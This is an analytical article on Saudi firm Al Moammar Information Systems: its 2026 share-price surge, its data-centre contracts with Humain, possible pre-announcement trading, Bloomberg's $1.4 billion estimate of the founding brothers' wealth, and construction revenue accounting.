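| Date in 2026 | Price in SAR | Change since the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 174 | |
| 25 January, highest price up to late April | 184.20 | +6% |
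| Late April | 174.80 | +0.5% |
| About 23 June | 218.20 | +25% |
| 24 August, close | About 304 | +75% |
| 25 August, close | 321.40 | +85% |
| 26 August, peak during trading | 338 | +94% |
| 26 August, from Bloomberg's market value | 325 | +87% |

Saudi Exchange lists the price at the start of the year as SAR 173, but its figure for the change since then, 0.46%, implies SAR 174, which also fits Bloomberg's 87%. The price for 24 August is calculated from Al-Eqtisadiah's report that the shares rose 5.7% to SAR 321.40 the next day.

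The March signing had no lasting effect on the price, and in late April the shares were still 5% below their January high. Investors had known about the project since December, so the signing mainly removed the risk that the deal would fall through. The war may also have held the price down, since drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March.

MIS has 30 million shares, so a rise of one riyal in the share price adds SAR 30 million to its market value. The share price rose by SAR 151 between the start of the year and 26 August. About SAR 130 of that, or 86%, came before 25 August. The shares gained SAR 17 on 25 August, the day MIS received the award letter. Judging by Bloomberg's figure for market value, they gained less than SAR 4 on the day MIS announced the award.

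The shares at first rose 5.2% on 26 August, to a record SAR 338, but by the middle of the session the gain had shrunk to 2.4%, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. At SAR 325, the gain would have been about 1%, adding roughly SAR 110 million to the value of a company that had just announced SAR 6.88 billion of new work. Investors may have already expected the order, or doubted that MIS would make much profit on it. Some may also have bought the day before because they knew about it.

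Investors appear to have been counting on more work well before the announcement. By 24 August the market value of MIS had risen by SAR 3.9 billion since January, while the only Humain building contract then public was worth SAR 1.64 billion without VAT. If MIS earned the same gross margin on that contract as on its whole business in 2025, 23.4%, the gross profit would be about SAR 380 million before salaries, interest and other costs, a tenth of the rise in market value.

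At that margin, even the full 250 megawatts would bring in only about SAR 1.8 billion of gross profit, while MIS's market value had risen by SAR 4.5 billion by 26 August. On any ordinary estimate, the profit from the Humain building work is too small to justify the whole increase, so investors must also have been paying for something else, most likely contracts they expected MIS to win later.

In April, MIS was worth about 55 times its 2025 net profit, which was already high, and by 26 August it was worth about 101 times. A high multiple of past profit is reasonable when a company is about to grow several times over, but it leaves the shares vulnerable if the next large order goes to another builder.

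### What moved the shares between April and August

The shares rose 25% between late April and about 23 June, when Mubasher quoted them at SAR 218.20. Mubasher's *سهم "إم آي إس" يسجل أعلى مستوى خلال 52 أسبوعاً* attributed their 52-week high to the June hosting award.

The award can explain only part of that rise. Al-Eqtisadiah published its report on the evening of 22 June, which suggests that MIS announced the award after trading had finished. The Saudi exchange doesn't let an established share rise by more than 10% in a day. The shares were at SAR 218.20 on 23 June, so they must have cost at least SAR 198 the day before, which is already above the January high. More than half of the increase since April therefore probably came before the award was public.

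The shares rose another 39% between about 23 June and 24 August, the largest part of the year's gain. In July MIS and the Saudi Fransi Capital fund signed the memorandum to study three more data centres. MIS also signed the leasing agreement with Aramco. Telecompaper had reported the agreement by 7 August, and MIS probably announced it that week.

The Aramco deal may have helped convince investors that clients other than Humain wanted to use MIS's data centres. Aramco had been MIS's largest client in the years before MIS listed. But the deal is a framework agreement, under which Aramco sets the value through separate purchase orders at agreed prices, so it could bring in a lot of money over the five years or very little. The memorandum with the fund was only an agreement to study new centres, so neither announcement gave investors a firm sum to add to their forecasts.

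The second-quarter results may have mattered more. They would have been the first to include revenue from the Humain building, and they probably came out in August, judging by the previous year's date. Investors could also see that Humain needed far more capacity than it had ordered and that MIS was already building for it, so someone could have bet on a second order in July without inside knowledge.

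It also takes relatively little money to move the price. The brothers own half the shares and are unlikely to trade them often. In one session in late April, when the company was worth SAR 5.2 billion, investors traded only 23,558 MIS shares, for about SAR 4.1 million. With so little trading, a few funds buying into Saudi AI could raise the price considerably. This probably explains part of the summer's rise, although it is hard to say how much.

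### Trading before the announcements

Al-Eqtisadiah found unusually heavy trading in MIS shares just before the company disclosed each of its two building awards from Humain.

On 25 August, the day before MIS disclosed the expansion, investors traded SAR 85 million of its shares, 264% more than in the previous session and 362% more than the average of the previous 90 sessions. The shares rose by as much as 7.6%, to about SAR 327, before closing at a record SAR 321.40. The day's high was slightly above the SAR 325 implied by Bloomberg's figure after the news.

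The value of MIS shares traded rose even more sharply before the December award, by 318% over the previous session, mainly because that session had been very quiet, at about SAR 3 million. The SAR 12.8 million traded was 44% above the 90-session average of SAR 8.9 million. The shares rose by 2.8% that day, while the Saudi market gained 0.4% and the index for software and IT services companies hardly moved. On its own, this would be a fairly ordinary good day for a small company's shares.

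Insider trading, which is illegal in Saudi Arabia, could produce this pattern. A project of this size involves many people before it becomes public, at both companies and probably at suppliers and banks. In October 2025, a week passed between Humain's decision on the colocation project and the letter to MIS. If the August award followed a similar course, some people would have known about it well before 25 August.

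That day's trading may also have an innocent explanation. The five-year hosting contract became public on 25 August, but the time of the announcement is unclear. Mubasher's report was online by 4.32 pm, after the market had closed. MIS often makes announcements before trading starts. The five most recent ones on its exchange page in late April all came out between 7.48 and 9.49 am. If MIS did the same with the hosting contract, investors had public news to trade on all day. I would still not expect that news to cause so much buying if the contract was the June award, because investors had known about it for two months.

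The two cases are also a small sample. MIS made about seven announcements of awards and contracts with Humain between October 2025 and August 2026, and Al-Eqtisadiah gave trading figures for two of them. Those two involved the most new money, so a leak would be most profitable there, but it would help to know whether trading also rose before the others. MIS also makes announcements often, including five in the 20 days to 19 April, so some busy trading days will come just before an announcement by chance.

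Al-Eqtisadiah did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and its article included no response from MIS or the Capital Market Authority. The August figures are suspicious enough to justify checking who bought the shares that day and whether they had links to either company. The regulator can obtain records of the buyers, but outside investors can see only prices and total trading volume.

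## How the brothers' fortune was put at $1.4 billion

Bloomberg valued MIS at SAR 9.75 billion, which made Ibrahim and Khalid Al Moammar's shares in the company worth about $1.3 billion. The other $0.1 billion in Bloomberg's $1.4 billion estimate is most likely cash from dividends and earlier share sales. Ibrahim's shares were worth about $730 million and Khalid's about $575 million, so neither brother was a billionaire on his own.

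### How Bloomberg values a fortune

El Chmouri and Sazonov took the $1.4 billion figure from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a daily estimate of the wealth of the world's richest people. The index ranks 500 people, whose fortunes averaged about $24 billion at the end of 2025, so the brothers are almost certainly too far down to appear in it. Bloomberg explains its calculations in the profiles of the people it ranks, so it probably hasn't published an explanation for the brothers' fortune.

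Bloomberg values a stake in a listed company by multiplying the number of shares by the latest closing price and converting the result to dollars at the current exchange rate, according to the launch notice that Price (2012) reproduced in *Reference*. The conversion adds no uncertainty here because the riyal's rate is fixed to the dollar.

Valuing other assets takes more guesswork. Bloomberg generally adds an estimate of a person's cash and investments, based on dividends, share sales and taxes. Taxes should make little difference to the brothers, since Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' personal income. Morin, a consultant at the research firm Helen Brown Group, explains that Bloomberg leaves out private holdings it cannot verify and listed shares that the owner has pledged as collateral. It makes no assumptions about personal debt, so it can overstate the wealth of someone who has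 borrowed heavily without pledging listed shares. Bloomberg's total for the brothers is higher than the value of their whole stake, so it evidently did not treat any large part of the stake as pledged.

The index had critics from the start. McIntyre (2012), in *Bloomberg's Meaningless Billionaire Index*, argued that daily figures were bound to be inaccurate, because Bloomberg cannot know each day what private assets are worth or whether a billionaire has quietly sold some shares. Uncertainty about private assets affects at most about 7% of the brothers' total, and the concern about quiet sales hardly applies because the Saudi exchange publishes the holdings of MIS's directors for each trading day.

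### Two unequal holdings

On 23 April 2026 Ibrahim owned 27.99% of MIS and Khalid 22.12%, according to Saudi Exchange. Simply Wall St's *Al Moammar Information Systems Company* lists 8,398,300 shares for Ibrahim and 6,636,024 for Khalid. Together they owned 15,034,324 of the company's 30 million shares, or 50.1%.

Simply Wall St also lists a third large shareholder, Abdullah bin Al-Moammar, with 6,636,024 shares. This is almost certainly Khalid again, since the two holdings are identical and Abdullah was his father's name. Counting him twice raises insiders' apparent stake in MIS from 50.2% to 72.3%.

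| Share price | Date in 2026 | Ibrahim | Khalid | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR 174 | Start of the year | $390 million | $308 million | $698 million |
| SAR 321.40 | 25 August, close | $720 million | $569 million | $1,289 million |
| SAR 325 | 26 August, from Bloomberg's market value | $728 million | $575 million | $1,303 million |
| SAR 338 | 26 August, peak during trading | $757 million | $598 million | $1,355 million |
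| SAR 304 | 27 August, close | $681 million | $538 million | $1,219 million |

Bloomberg's headline referred to a "billion-dollar fortune", which is accurate for the brothers combined. The Russian news agency Prime retold the story the same day under a headline that called them billionaires. They do not hold equal shares of the $1.4 billion, but even if all of the unexplained $0.1 billion belonged to Ibrahim, he would have only about $0.83 billion.

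The brothers' MIS shares are together worth at least $1 billion as long as the price stays above about SAR 249. The price would have to rise to about SAR 447 for Ibrahim's shares alone to be worth $1 billion, and to about SAR 565 for Khalid's.

According to Morin, Bloomberg credits a stake to an individual family member if it can verify the holding and the person is actively involved in the business. Under that rule, it would normally have counted the brothers separately and found two fortunes of less than $1 billion each. It may have combined them because they control MIS only together, or because neither has had an executive job there since 2017.

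### The other $0.1 billion

A fortune of "about $1.4 billion" could be from $1.35 billion to $1.45 billion, so the part that the MIS shares don't account for is roughly $50 million to $150 million.

The brothers have received at least that lower amount in cash. They sold shares for SAR 143 million, or $38 million, when MIS listed in 2019. According to Saudi Exchange, MIS also paid five dividends totalling SAR 6.40 per share between April 2025 and April 2026, which would have brought them another $26 million. That makes $64 million, not counting dividends from other years or any return on the money. They probably spent some of it on more MIS shares, because their combined holding has grown from 46% to just over 50% since the listing.

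They may also own parts of private companies. Both sit on the boards of Esri Saudi Arabia, a mapping software company, and Digital Maps. Zonebourse's *Khalid Al-Moammer* describes Khalid as a partner in Esri Saudi Arabia and in Saudi Industrial Gas, which makes gas for hospitals and factories. The industrial gas group Linde acquired Saudi Industrial Gas in 2008, so any share Khalid has in it is probably small. Bloomberg would have counted these interests only if it could verify them.

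Bloomberg may instead have used a higher share price, though cash is the simpler explanation. At the day's peak of SAR 338, the brothers' stake was worth $1.355 billion, which rounds to $1.4 billion. But the index is supposed to use closing prices, and the market value in the same article implies a price of SAR 325.

### Why the brothers could not sell at SAR 325

Each SAR 10 change in the share price raises or lowers the value of the brothers' stake by $40 million. The shares closed at SAR 304 on 27 August, according to Al Rajhi Capital's *Daily Market Report* (2026) of 30 August, so the stake lost about $84 million in the day after Bloomberg's article. The price was almost the same as on 24 August, before MIS received the award letter, although investors now knew about another SAR 6.88 billion of work.

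The brothers could not have sold their shares for $1.3 billion on the exchange. Investors traded an average of 99,540 MIS shares a day over three months in early 2026, according to Investing.com's *Al Moammar Information Systems Co CJSC (7200)*. At that rate, the brothers would need 151 trading days to sell their 15 million shares, even if nobody else sold any. Large sellers usually stay well below the total volume to avoid pushing the price down. At a tenth of that volume, the brothers would need about six years.

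Trading was busier in August, with about 300,000 shares traded on the 25th, but buyers would also react to the news that the chairman and his brother were selling. The brothers would lose their majority after selling only about 34,000 shares, worth $3 million at SAR 325.

A single buyer for the whole stake might pay more than the quoted price because it would get control of MIS. But much of what it paid for would be work that Humain and other state clients have yet to order, and a new owner could not be sure of getting it. It is hard to say whether the premium for control would outweigh that risk.

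At MIS's recent quarterly dividend rate of SAR 0.80 per share, the brothers receive about $13 million a year and would need about a century to collect $1.3 billion. The most practical way to raise cash from the stake would be to borrow against the shares, as many owners of listed companies do to avoid giving up control. Bloomberg would then exclude the pledged shares from its estimate, which would lower the published figure.

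### What the contract could earn

At SAR 325 a share, MIS was worth about 101 times its 2025 net profit. Argaam put earnings excluding unusual items at SAR 1.65 per share, about half the reported figure, which makes the multiple 197.

The enlarged Humain contract is worth about SAR 7.6 billion without VAT, so it should raise profit. The table compares the possible profit with the SAR 4.5 billion that MIS's market value had gained since January. The margins are net of salaries, interest and other overheads.

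| Net margin | Profit on the whole contract | Share of the gain in market value | Brothers' half of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | SAR 380 million | 8% | $51 million |
| 10% | SAR 760 million | 17% | $102 million |
| 20% | SAR 1,520 million | 34% | $204 million |

Even a 20% margin would cover only a third of the gain, and MIS is unlikely to earn that much. Its net margin in 2025 was 7.6%, helped by gains on investments. Much of the cost of a data centre is equipment such as generators, transformers and cooling plant, which a contractor buys from manufacturers and can't mark up much. MIS also has to share the work. In September it awarded its affiliate Edarat SAR 197.8 million for design, supervision and commissioning at the extra 200 megawatts, as Al Rajhi Capital noted. That is about 3% of the value of the expansion, and MIS will get back some of the profit because it owns 30% of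 Edarat.

The table's figures are also generous because they include the first 50 megawatts. Humain awarded that part before the end of 2025, so the January share price should already have reflected it. The expansion alone is worth about SAR 6 billion without VAT, and a 20% margin on that would equal only about a quarter of the rise. Shareholders would also have to wait for the money, perhaps for several years, which makes it worth less today.

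It is reasonable to value MIS on the profit it can earn every year rather than on a single contract, but that profit would have to rise a lot to support the price. The Saudi market as a whole traded at 16.8 times profit on 25 August, according to Al Rajhi Capital. To be worth SAR 9.75 billion at that multiple, MIS would have to earn about SAR 580 million a year, six times its profit in 2025.

Suppose MIS's existing business keeps earning SAR 96 million and building data centres brings in the rest. At the Humain expansion's price per megawatt and a 10% margin, MIS would have to find clients for, and build, about 160 megawatts every year. At a 20% margin, it would need about 80. Chief executive Abdullah Al-Ghamdi aims for a fifth of the market, and a fifth of Humain's target for 2030 would be about 76 megawatts a year from 2026. MIS would therefore have to meet his aim and earn an unusually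 high margin, or build about twice as much at a normal margin.

### Other work that investors may have been counting on

The prospect of further orders from Humain is the most plausible reason for the rest of the rise. Humain wants 1,900 megawatts by 2030, and a contractor already on its sites has an advantage in winning more work. But in August, the size of those orders and MIS's share of them were still guesses.

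The Saudi Fransi Capital fund could also give MIS more building work. TradeArabia's *MIS signs MoU to explore development of three new Saudi data centres* (2026) reported in July that MIS and the fund would study further sites. If the fund went ahead with all 48 megawatts at the price of its last expansion, MIS would get about SAR 2 billion of work. At a 10% margin, MIS would make a profit of SAR 200 million, equal to 4% of the rise in its market value.

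Hosting looks more attractive than building because the income recurs, but the contracts so far are small. The June award from Humain should bring in at least SAR 66 million a year before VAT. Even if MIS kept all of the rent and half of that was profit, the company would earn only about SAR 166 million over five years.

In late November 2025, Al-Ghamdi had given Argaam a much larger figure, a project pipeline of nearly SAR 11 billion, according to AlJazira Capital (2025). A pipeline, unlike a backlog, can include work that a company only hopes to win. Investors also knew the figure before January, so it cannot by itself explain why they paid so much more for the shares in August.

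MIS's older business was still winning contracts. In March the National Water Company awarded it an IT services project worth SAR 64.8 million, according to Mubasher Info's *Al Moammar Information Systems Co (MIS) News*. In August MIS signed a three-year contract worth SAR 80.9 million with the Capital Market Authority, which also regulates MIS, according to Al Rajhi Capital. MIS has always needed a steady supply of new contracts to replace the ones that end, so these are a reason to expect the old business to continue but give little reason to value it at twice as much as in January.

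By 25 August, MIS shares had gained 85% since the start of the year, while the Saudi market had gained 7.1% and its software and services index had lost 4.3%. General enthusiasm for Saudi technology shares therefore does not explain the rise either. Investors who wanted to bet on Saudi AI had few listed companies to choose from, which may have pushed up MIS's share price.

Few professional investors seem to have been checking that price. Institutions owned only 3.5% of MIS in February, according to Simply Wall St, and Vanguard and BlackRock held more than nine-tenths of that. Both firms are best known for index funds, which buy shares because they are in an index, regardless of price. Private individuals appear to own most of the shares that the brothers do not.

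### Brokers' estimates

The published price targets for MIS were far below SAR 325, but they predate the expansion, and some are less informative than they look.

Investing.com showed a price target of SAR 145 in early 2026, when the shares cost SAR 158.40. Around June, with the shares at SAR 185.20, ValueInvesting.io's *7200.SR Stock Forecast & Price Target* gave a low target of SAR 146.45, an average of SAR 147.90 and a high of SAR 152.25, along with a "sell" rating from nine analysts. These targets are exactly 1%, 2% and 5% above SAR 145, so they are probably one broker's target with fixed percentages added. The count of nine analysts is also doubtful, since Simply Wall St lists only three, from two firms, Al Rajhi Capital and U Capital.

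Alpha Spread's *Al Moammar Information Systems Co CJSC* gives a wider range of targets, from SAR 121.20 to SAR 230.48, with an average of SAR 159.29. The low and high fit the same pattern, and removing the added percentages gives SAR 120 and SAR 219.50. So brokers seem to have disagreed a good deal about MIS early in the year, but even the highest target was about a third below the price on 26 August.

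Al Rajhi Capital's profit forecasts are more useful because they come straight from a broker. (Its parent, Al Rajhi Bank, is a client of MIS.) At the closing price on 25 August, MIS traded at 73.7 times the profit Al Rajhi Capital expected for 2026 and 67.1 times its forecast for 2027. Those were the highest multiples the broker gave for any company, though it left out any above 100. The IT company Solutions traded at 14.3 times expected 2026 profit and Elm, another large technology company, at 18.6 times.

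The multiples imply that Al Rajhi Capital expected MIS to earn about SAR 131 million in 2026 and SAR 144 million in 2027. Its 30 August report had lower multiples because the share price had fallen, but the implied profits were the same, so the broker had not yet changed its forecasts in response to the award.

The 2027 forecast was therefore probably too low. If MIS built a quarter of the extra 200 megawatts in 2027 at a 5% margin, it would earn about SAR 75 million more, raising the forecast by half. The shares would still have cost about 44 times that year's profit. Investors who bought at SAR 321 needed much better margins or a lot more work after that.

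### State spending and private fortunes

El Chmouri and Sazonov present the brothers' $1.4 billion as an example of "the fortunes being minted" as Saudi Arabia makes AI central to its economic plans. The caption to their article describes private fortunes arising from state-backed investment in technology across the Gulf, where sovereign wealth funds oversee more than $4 trillion.

The link holds for MIS, since Humain belongs to the state's fund, its orders transformed MIS's prospects, and two private shareholders own half of MIS. But the Al Moammars' fortune is the only private one in the article. Its other examples are Khazna, a state-backed data centre company in the Emirates, and Center3, which has built nearly half of Saudi Arabia's data centres and belongs to the state-controlled telecoms company STC. The article also mentions Qatar's sovereign fund, which is investing alongside the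 Canadian asset manager Brookfield. These cases suggest that state companies and large foreign investors are taking much of the Gulf's AI work, and that MIS may be an exception.

Prime went further than Bloomberg and wrote that the brothers embody a new class of Saudi entrepreneurs enriched by AI, but one family is weak evidence of such a class. Prime also wrote that they started the business almost half a century ago, though neither brother founded it.

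Most of the brothers' new wealth came from investors' willingness to pay more for MIS shares, not directly from the state. The brothers' stake gained about $605 million between the start of the year and 26 August. Their half of the profit on the whole Humain contract would be about $100 million at a 10% margin, and MIS had earned little of it by then. The rest of the gain depends on the share price and can disappear even if Humain cancels nothing.

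The brothers were also rich before Humain existed. Zonebourse valued Khalid's stake at $259 million in March 2024, more than a year before Humain's launch. He owned 7,500 fewer shares then than in 2026, so almost all of the later increase in the stake's value came from the share price. If Ibrahim already had his present holding, the pair's shares were worth about $590 million, or 45% of their value in August 2026. MIS had started building data centres by then, but it had relied mainly on government IT contracts for decades, so state spending was making the family wealthy long before anyone described it as AI investment.

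Whether this is a problem depends partly on what Humain gets for its money. Private wealth is an intended result of Vision 2030, which aims to raise the private sector's share of the economy to 65%. If MIS builds at a fair price, its owners' profit is a normal cost of hiring a contractor. The only available price comparison does not suggest that Humain is overpaying. A stronger objection would be that a state buyer can make the owners of a few favoured suppliers rich by choosing those companies, even at a fair price. The share price partly supports this objection, because investors were paying mostly for contracts that Humain and other clients had not yet awarded.

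## Work orders and profits, September to December 2026

In the first ten days of October 2026, Humain ordered about four-fifths of the work in its enlarged contract with MIS. The orders made the contract much firmer than it had been in August, when MIS had only an award letter. MIS made less profit in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, although it had been building Humain's first 50 megawatts since the spring.

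### The agreement and the first four orders

MIS and Humain signed the agreement on 19 September, about ten days later than they had planned. It replaced the March contract. MIS told investors the change would not affect the value or progress of the work already under way, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. MIS also promised to announce each work order as it arrived, with its value, its duration and the period in which it would affect results.

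Order 1, which MIS received on 1 October, covered 50 megawatts that MIS was already building under the March contract. The work needed its own order once the new agreement replaced that contract. Humain's new commitments began with order 2, which MIS received on Sunday 4 October, according to Argaam's *إم آي إس تستلم أمر العمل رقم 2 من هيوماين*. Orders 3 and 4 arrived together the following Saturday, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" تتلقى أمري عمل من "هيوماين" بأكثر من 270%* (2026).

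| Work order | Received in 2026 | Share of 2025 revenue | Value with VAT | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original 50 MW) | 1 October | Over 148% | SAR 1.88 billion | Probably until March 2027 |
| 2 | 4 October | Over 135% | SAR 1.72 billion | Probably 16 months |
| 3 | 10 October | Over 135% | SAR 1.72 billion | 16 months |
| 4 | 10 October | Over 135% | SAR 1.72 billion | 16 months |
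| Ordered so far | | Over 553% | SAR 7.04 billion | |
| Rest of the agreement | | About 136% | SAR 1.73 billion | |

Without VAT, the four orders are worth about SAR 6.1 billion, of which SAR 4.5 billion is new work.

Humain ordered most of its project within three weeks of signing, much faster than MIS's other large construction client, the Saudi Fransi Capital fund. The fund took about four months to send its first notice under the 2025 framework agreement, and at that point MIS could give a timetable for only 24 of the 112 megawatts.

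Orders 2, 3 and 4 are probably for 50 megawatts each. The expansion adds 200 megawatts and is worth about 541% of MIS's 2025 revenue. A quarter of that is 135.25%, which fits an order worth "more than 135%". One more order of the same size would complete the agreement:

148% + (4 × 135%) = 688%

MIS valued the whole agreement at more than 689%, and rounding can explain the missing percentage point. Judging by the prices, the project therefore seems to consist of five blocks of 50 megawatts, four of which Humain has ordered. Humain could have divided the work differently, for example by ordering equipment for every site first and construction later, but then three orders would be unlikely to have the same value.

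MIS does not appear to have announced a fifth order by early December. Two months is a short wait for a project of this size, but it is noticeable because the first four orders came within ten days. Humain may have planned the last block for later, or it may still need a site, a power connection or funding.

### When MIS could finish

If the 16 months run from the day MIS received the orders, orders 3 and 4 are due around 10 February 2028. Order 2 is probably due a few days earlier. The March contract gave MIS 12 months for the first block, so that block should be ready around March 2027.

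If Humain placed the order for the last block at the end of 2026 and it also ran for 16 months, MIS would finish the whole project around the end of April 2028. Each month of delay in ordering would probably push that date back by a month.

In August, investors could not tell whether the extra 200 megawatts would take one year or four. Because the blocks overlap, the orders suggest that at least 150 of them will take well under two years. Until the first block is finished, MIS will have about 200 megawatts under construction for Humain, as well as the fund's 24. It has four months longer for each new block than it had for the first, but it must build three times as much in parallel. It has not yet shown that it can deliver a block on time.

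If work proceeds at an even pace, orders 2, 3 and 4 would bring in about SAR 840 million of revenue a quarter. MIS's total revenue averaged SAR 318 million a quarter in 2025.

Around the start of September, Mubasher's *المعمر" تستثمر 1.2 مليار دولار لتوسعة مراكز البيانات في السعودية* reported that MIS would also invest $1.2 billion (SAR 4.5 billion) in expanding data centres. That is 13 times MIS's shareholders' equity at the end of 2025, so most of the money almost certainly has to come from someone else. The fund is the most likely source, because its planned 112-megawatt expansion would cost about $1.2 billion at the same price per megawatt as the first 72.

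### Lower profit in 2026

MIS made a net profit of SAR 20.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Argaam's *أرباح إم آي إس 76.42 مليون ريال بنهاية التسعة أشهر الأولى 2026*. The 2025 figures come from the company's filing, published by Mubasher as *Al Moammar Information Systems Co. (MIS) announces its Interim Financial results*.

| Net profit, SAR million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
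| First half | 66.1 | 55.7 | -16% |
| Third quarter | 25.1 | 20.8 | -17% |
| First nine months | 91.2 | 76.4 | -16% |

I would have expected a rise. If MIS built the first Humain block at an even pace from March, the block would bring in about SAR 410 million of revenue a quarter, more than the whole company's SAR 280 million in the third quarter of 2025. At a net margin of 5%, the block would earn about SAR 20 million a quarter, as much as the profit MIS reported for all its business. So either the work advanced slowly at first, or it earned very little, or something else reduced the profit.

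The comparison makes 2026 look a little worse than it was, however, because MIS's profit for the first nine months of 2025 included what the company said were SAR 28 million in gains from revaluing investments and selling shares. Without them it would have earned about SAR 63 million. If MIS had no such gains in 2026, its ordinary business earned about a fifth more than the year before. It had sold its stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by then, but it still owned units in the data centre fund, which can also rise in value.

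Even on that reading, the growth is small for a company whose shares had almost doubled. Before the August award, the brokerage Al Rajhi Capital expected MIS to earn about SAR 131 million in 2026. To reach that, MIS would need to earn SAR 55 million in the fourth quarter, more than two and a half times its third-quarter profit. It made SAR 4.8 million in the last quarter of 2025 and almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024, so it will probably fall short unless the new Humain orders add to profit quickly.

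The older business continued to win government work, including a SAR 64.6 million contract from the Saudi Data and AI Authority in September. In November, Al-Eqtisadiah's *المعمر" تتلقى أمر شراء من هيئة الزكاة بقيمة 65.7 مليون ريال* (2026) reported a SAR 65.7 million order from the tax and customs authority for Microsoft services. Both deals run for three years. Each of the new Humain orders is worth about 26 times as much as either deal.

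### How construction revenue can rise without profit

Under IFRS 15, the international accounting standard on revenue, a builder normally books revenue as the work advances if the client controls the building during construction. If it booked the sale only at handover, as a shop does, its accounts would show no revenue for a year or more and then one very large sale.

Many builders measure progress by cost. They divide what they have spent so far by the total they expect to spend, then multiply the result by the contract price to get revenue to date. Subtracting revenue from earlier periods gives the latest quarter's revenue.

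Suppose a builder wins an order for SAR 1,500 million excluding VAT, about the size of order 2, 3 or 4, and expects the work to cost SAR 1,350 million. In the second quarter, it finds that the total cost will be 5% higher.

| SAR million | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1,350 | 1,417.5 |
| Spent so far | 337.5 | 708.75 |
| Progress | 25% | 50% |
| Revenue in the quarter | 375 | 375 |
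| Gross profit in the quarter | 37.5 | 3.75 |

Revenue is the same in both quarters, but gross profit falls by nine-tenths. The higher cost estimate reduces the expected profit on the whole order from SAR 150 million to SAR 82.5 million. At the halfway point the builder should have booked half of that, SAR 41.25 million. It had already booked SAR 37.5 million in the first quarter, so only SAR 3.75 million is left for the second. If the expected cost rose above the contract price, the builder would have to book the entire expected loss at once.

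A builder's early profits therefore depend partly on judgement. A cautious company assumes higher costs at the start and reports more profit near the end if the work goes well. MIS may have done this with the first Humain block. If so, its weak profit in 2026 is a poor guide to what the project will finally earn.

Expensive equipment can have a similar effect. When generators or cooling plant arrive on site well before installation, IFRS 15 can require the builder to book revenue equal to their cost, with no profit. MIS could therefore report a large jump in revenue in a quarter when it mainly took deliveries.

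Revenue also depends on whether a company acts as principal or agent. A principal controls the goods before the client gets them and books the full price, while an agent arranges a sale between two others and books only its commission. According to Mubasher, MIS blamed this distinction for most of the 8% fall in its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2025. Gross profit rose by 24% between the same quarters, so revenue alone was a poor guide to how the business was doing even before the Humain work began.

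If Humain paid three months after MIS did the work, it would owe MIS about SAR 840 million at any given time on orders 2, 3 and 4 alone, more than twice MIS's equity at the end of 2025. Borrowing that amount at an assumed 6% interest rate would cost SAR 50 million a year, over half of MIS's 2025 net profit. Advance payments from Humain or suppliers willing to wait for their money would reduce the need to borrow, so the payment terms may matter as much to MIS as the price.

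MIS must also make provisions for unpaid work, even before a client misses a payment. These provisions increased by SAR 11.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, when operating profit was SAR 38.9 million.

Overheads can also rise before revenue does, because a company preparing to build several data centres at once has to hire before it can book much of the revenue. MIS's general and administrative expenses rose by SAR 28 million in 2025, which Argaam attributed to employees, professional services and subsidiaries.

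In the first nine months of 2023, during an earlier building project for the Saudi Fransi Capital fund, MIS's revenue grew by 146% but its net profit fell by 43%, according to Argaam's *MIS earns SAR 26.7 mln in 9M 2023* (2023).

| First nine months, SAR million | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 476 | 1,171 |
| Gross profit | 129 | 214 |
| Gross profit as share of revenue | 27% | 18% |
| Operating profit | 60 | 148 |
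| Net profit | 47 | 27 |

The margin shrank by a third, probably because building work earns less profit per riyal of revenue than IT services. Operating profit still more than doubled, but write-downs on contract assets and unpaid bills exceeded that gain, so net profit was SAR 20 million lower than a year earlier. The Humain project is much larger than the work MIS did in 2023 and its price per megawatt is lower, so a repeat of these write-downs would reduce profit more.

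Net profit for 2026 is not enough to tell which of these explanations applies. Higher revenue with a falling gross margin would point to a low price or rising costs. Healthy gross profit alongside large unpaid balances and interest costs would suggest that Humain was paying slowly. If revenue had hardly grown, the most likely reason would be a slow start on site. That would be the least worrying of these explanations for the project's eventual profit, but it would make the 2027 deadline harder to meet.

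### The share price and the brothers' stake

On 11 October, the day MIS disclosed orders 3 and 4, Al-Eqtisadiah put the company's market value at more than SAR 9 billion. That implies a share price of at least SAR 300, and below SAR 333 if the newspaper was rounding down to the nearest billion. The shares had closed at SAR 304 on 27 August, so the October orders do not seem to have changed the price much. Investors already knew the total value of the agreement, and mainly learned from the orders that the work would come sooner than they might have feared.

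At prices in that range, the brothers' shares were worth between $1.20 billion and $1.34 billion. Ibrahim's shares were worth at least $672 million and Khalid's at least $531 million. The price would have had to fall 17% from SAR 300 to bring their combined stake below $1 billion.

The brothers had probably not sold any significant number of shares. In September Al-Eqtisadiah gave their holdings as 27% and 22%, which would mean they had lost their majority, but three weeks later it reported that they held more than 50%. The September figures look like the April holdings of 27.99% and 22.12% without the decimals. The September article also gave MIS's share capital as SAR 500 million, or 50 million shares at the nominal value of SAR 10. This is probably a mistake, since at around SAR 300 a share MIS would be worth about SAR 15 billion.

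MIS shares became more expensive relative to profit even though their price had fallen from its peak. The company earned about SAR 81 million in the four quarters to September 2026, and its market value of SAR 9 billion was 111 times that. On 26 August, its market value had been 101 times its 2025 profit.

The orders improve the outlook for 2027. If work proceeded evenly, MIS would complete three-quarters of orders 2, 3 and 4 that year and book about SAR 3.4 billion of revenue from them. A 5% net margin would add about SAR 170 million to the SAR 144 million profit that Al Rajhi Capital expected before the award, and a 10% margin would add about SAR 340 million. At a market value of SAR 9 billion, the shares would cost about 29 times the year's profit with the 5% margin, or about 19 times with the 10% margin. The lower multiple is close to the 16.8 at which the Saudi market traded in August.

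But most of this profit would disappear in 2028 unless Humain or another client ordered more work. Investors usually pay a low multiple for profit they expect to last little more than a year.

The market value of 11 October also predates the third-quarter results, so it does not reflect investors' reaction to the lower profit. MIS published its 2025 results on 31 March 2026, according to Saudi Exchange. If MIS keeps to the same timetable, the first accounts to include orders 3 and 4 will come out around the time Humain's first 50 megawatts are due.

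## How Humain pays for its data centres, and who else builds them

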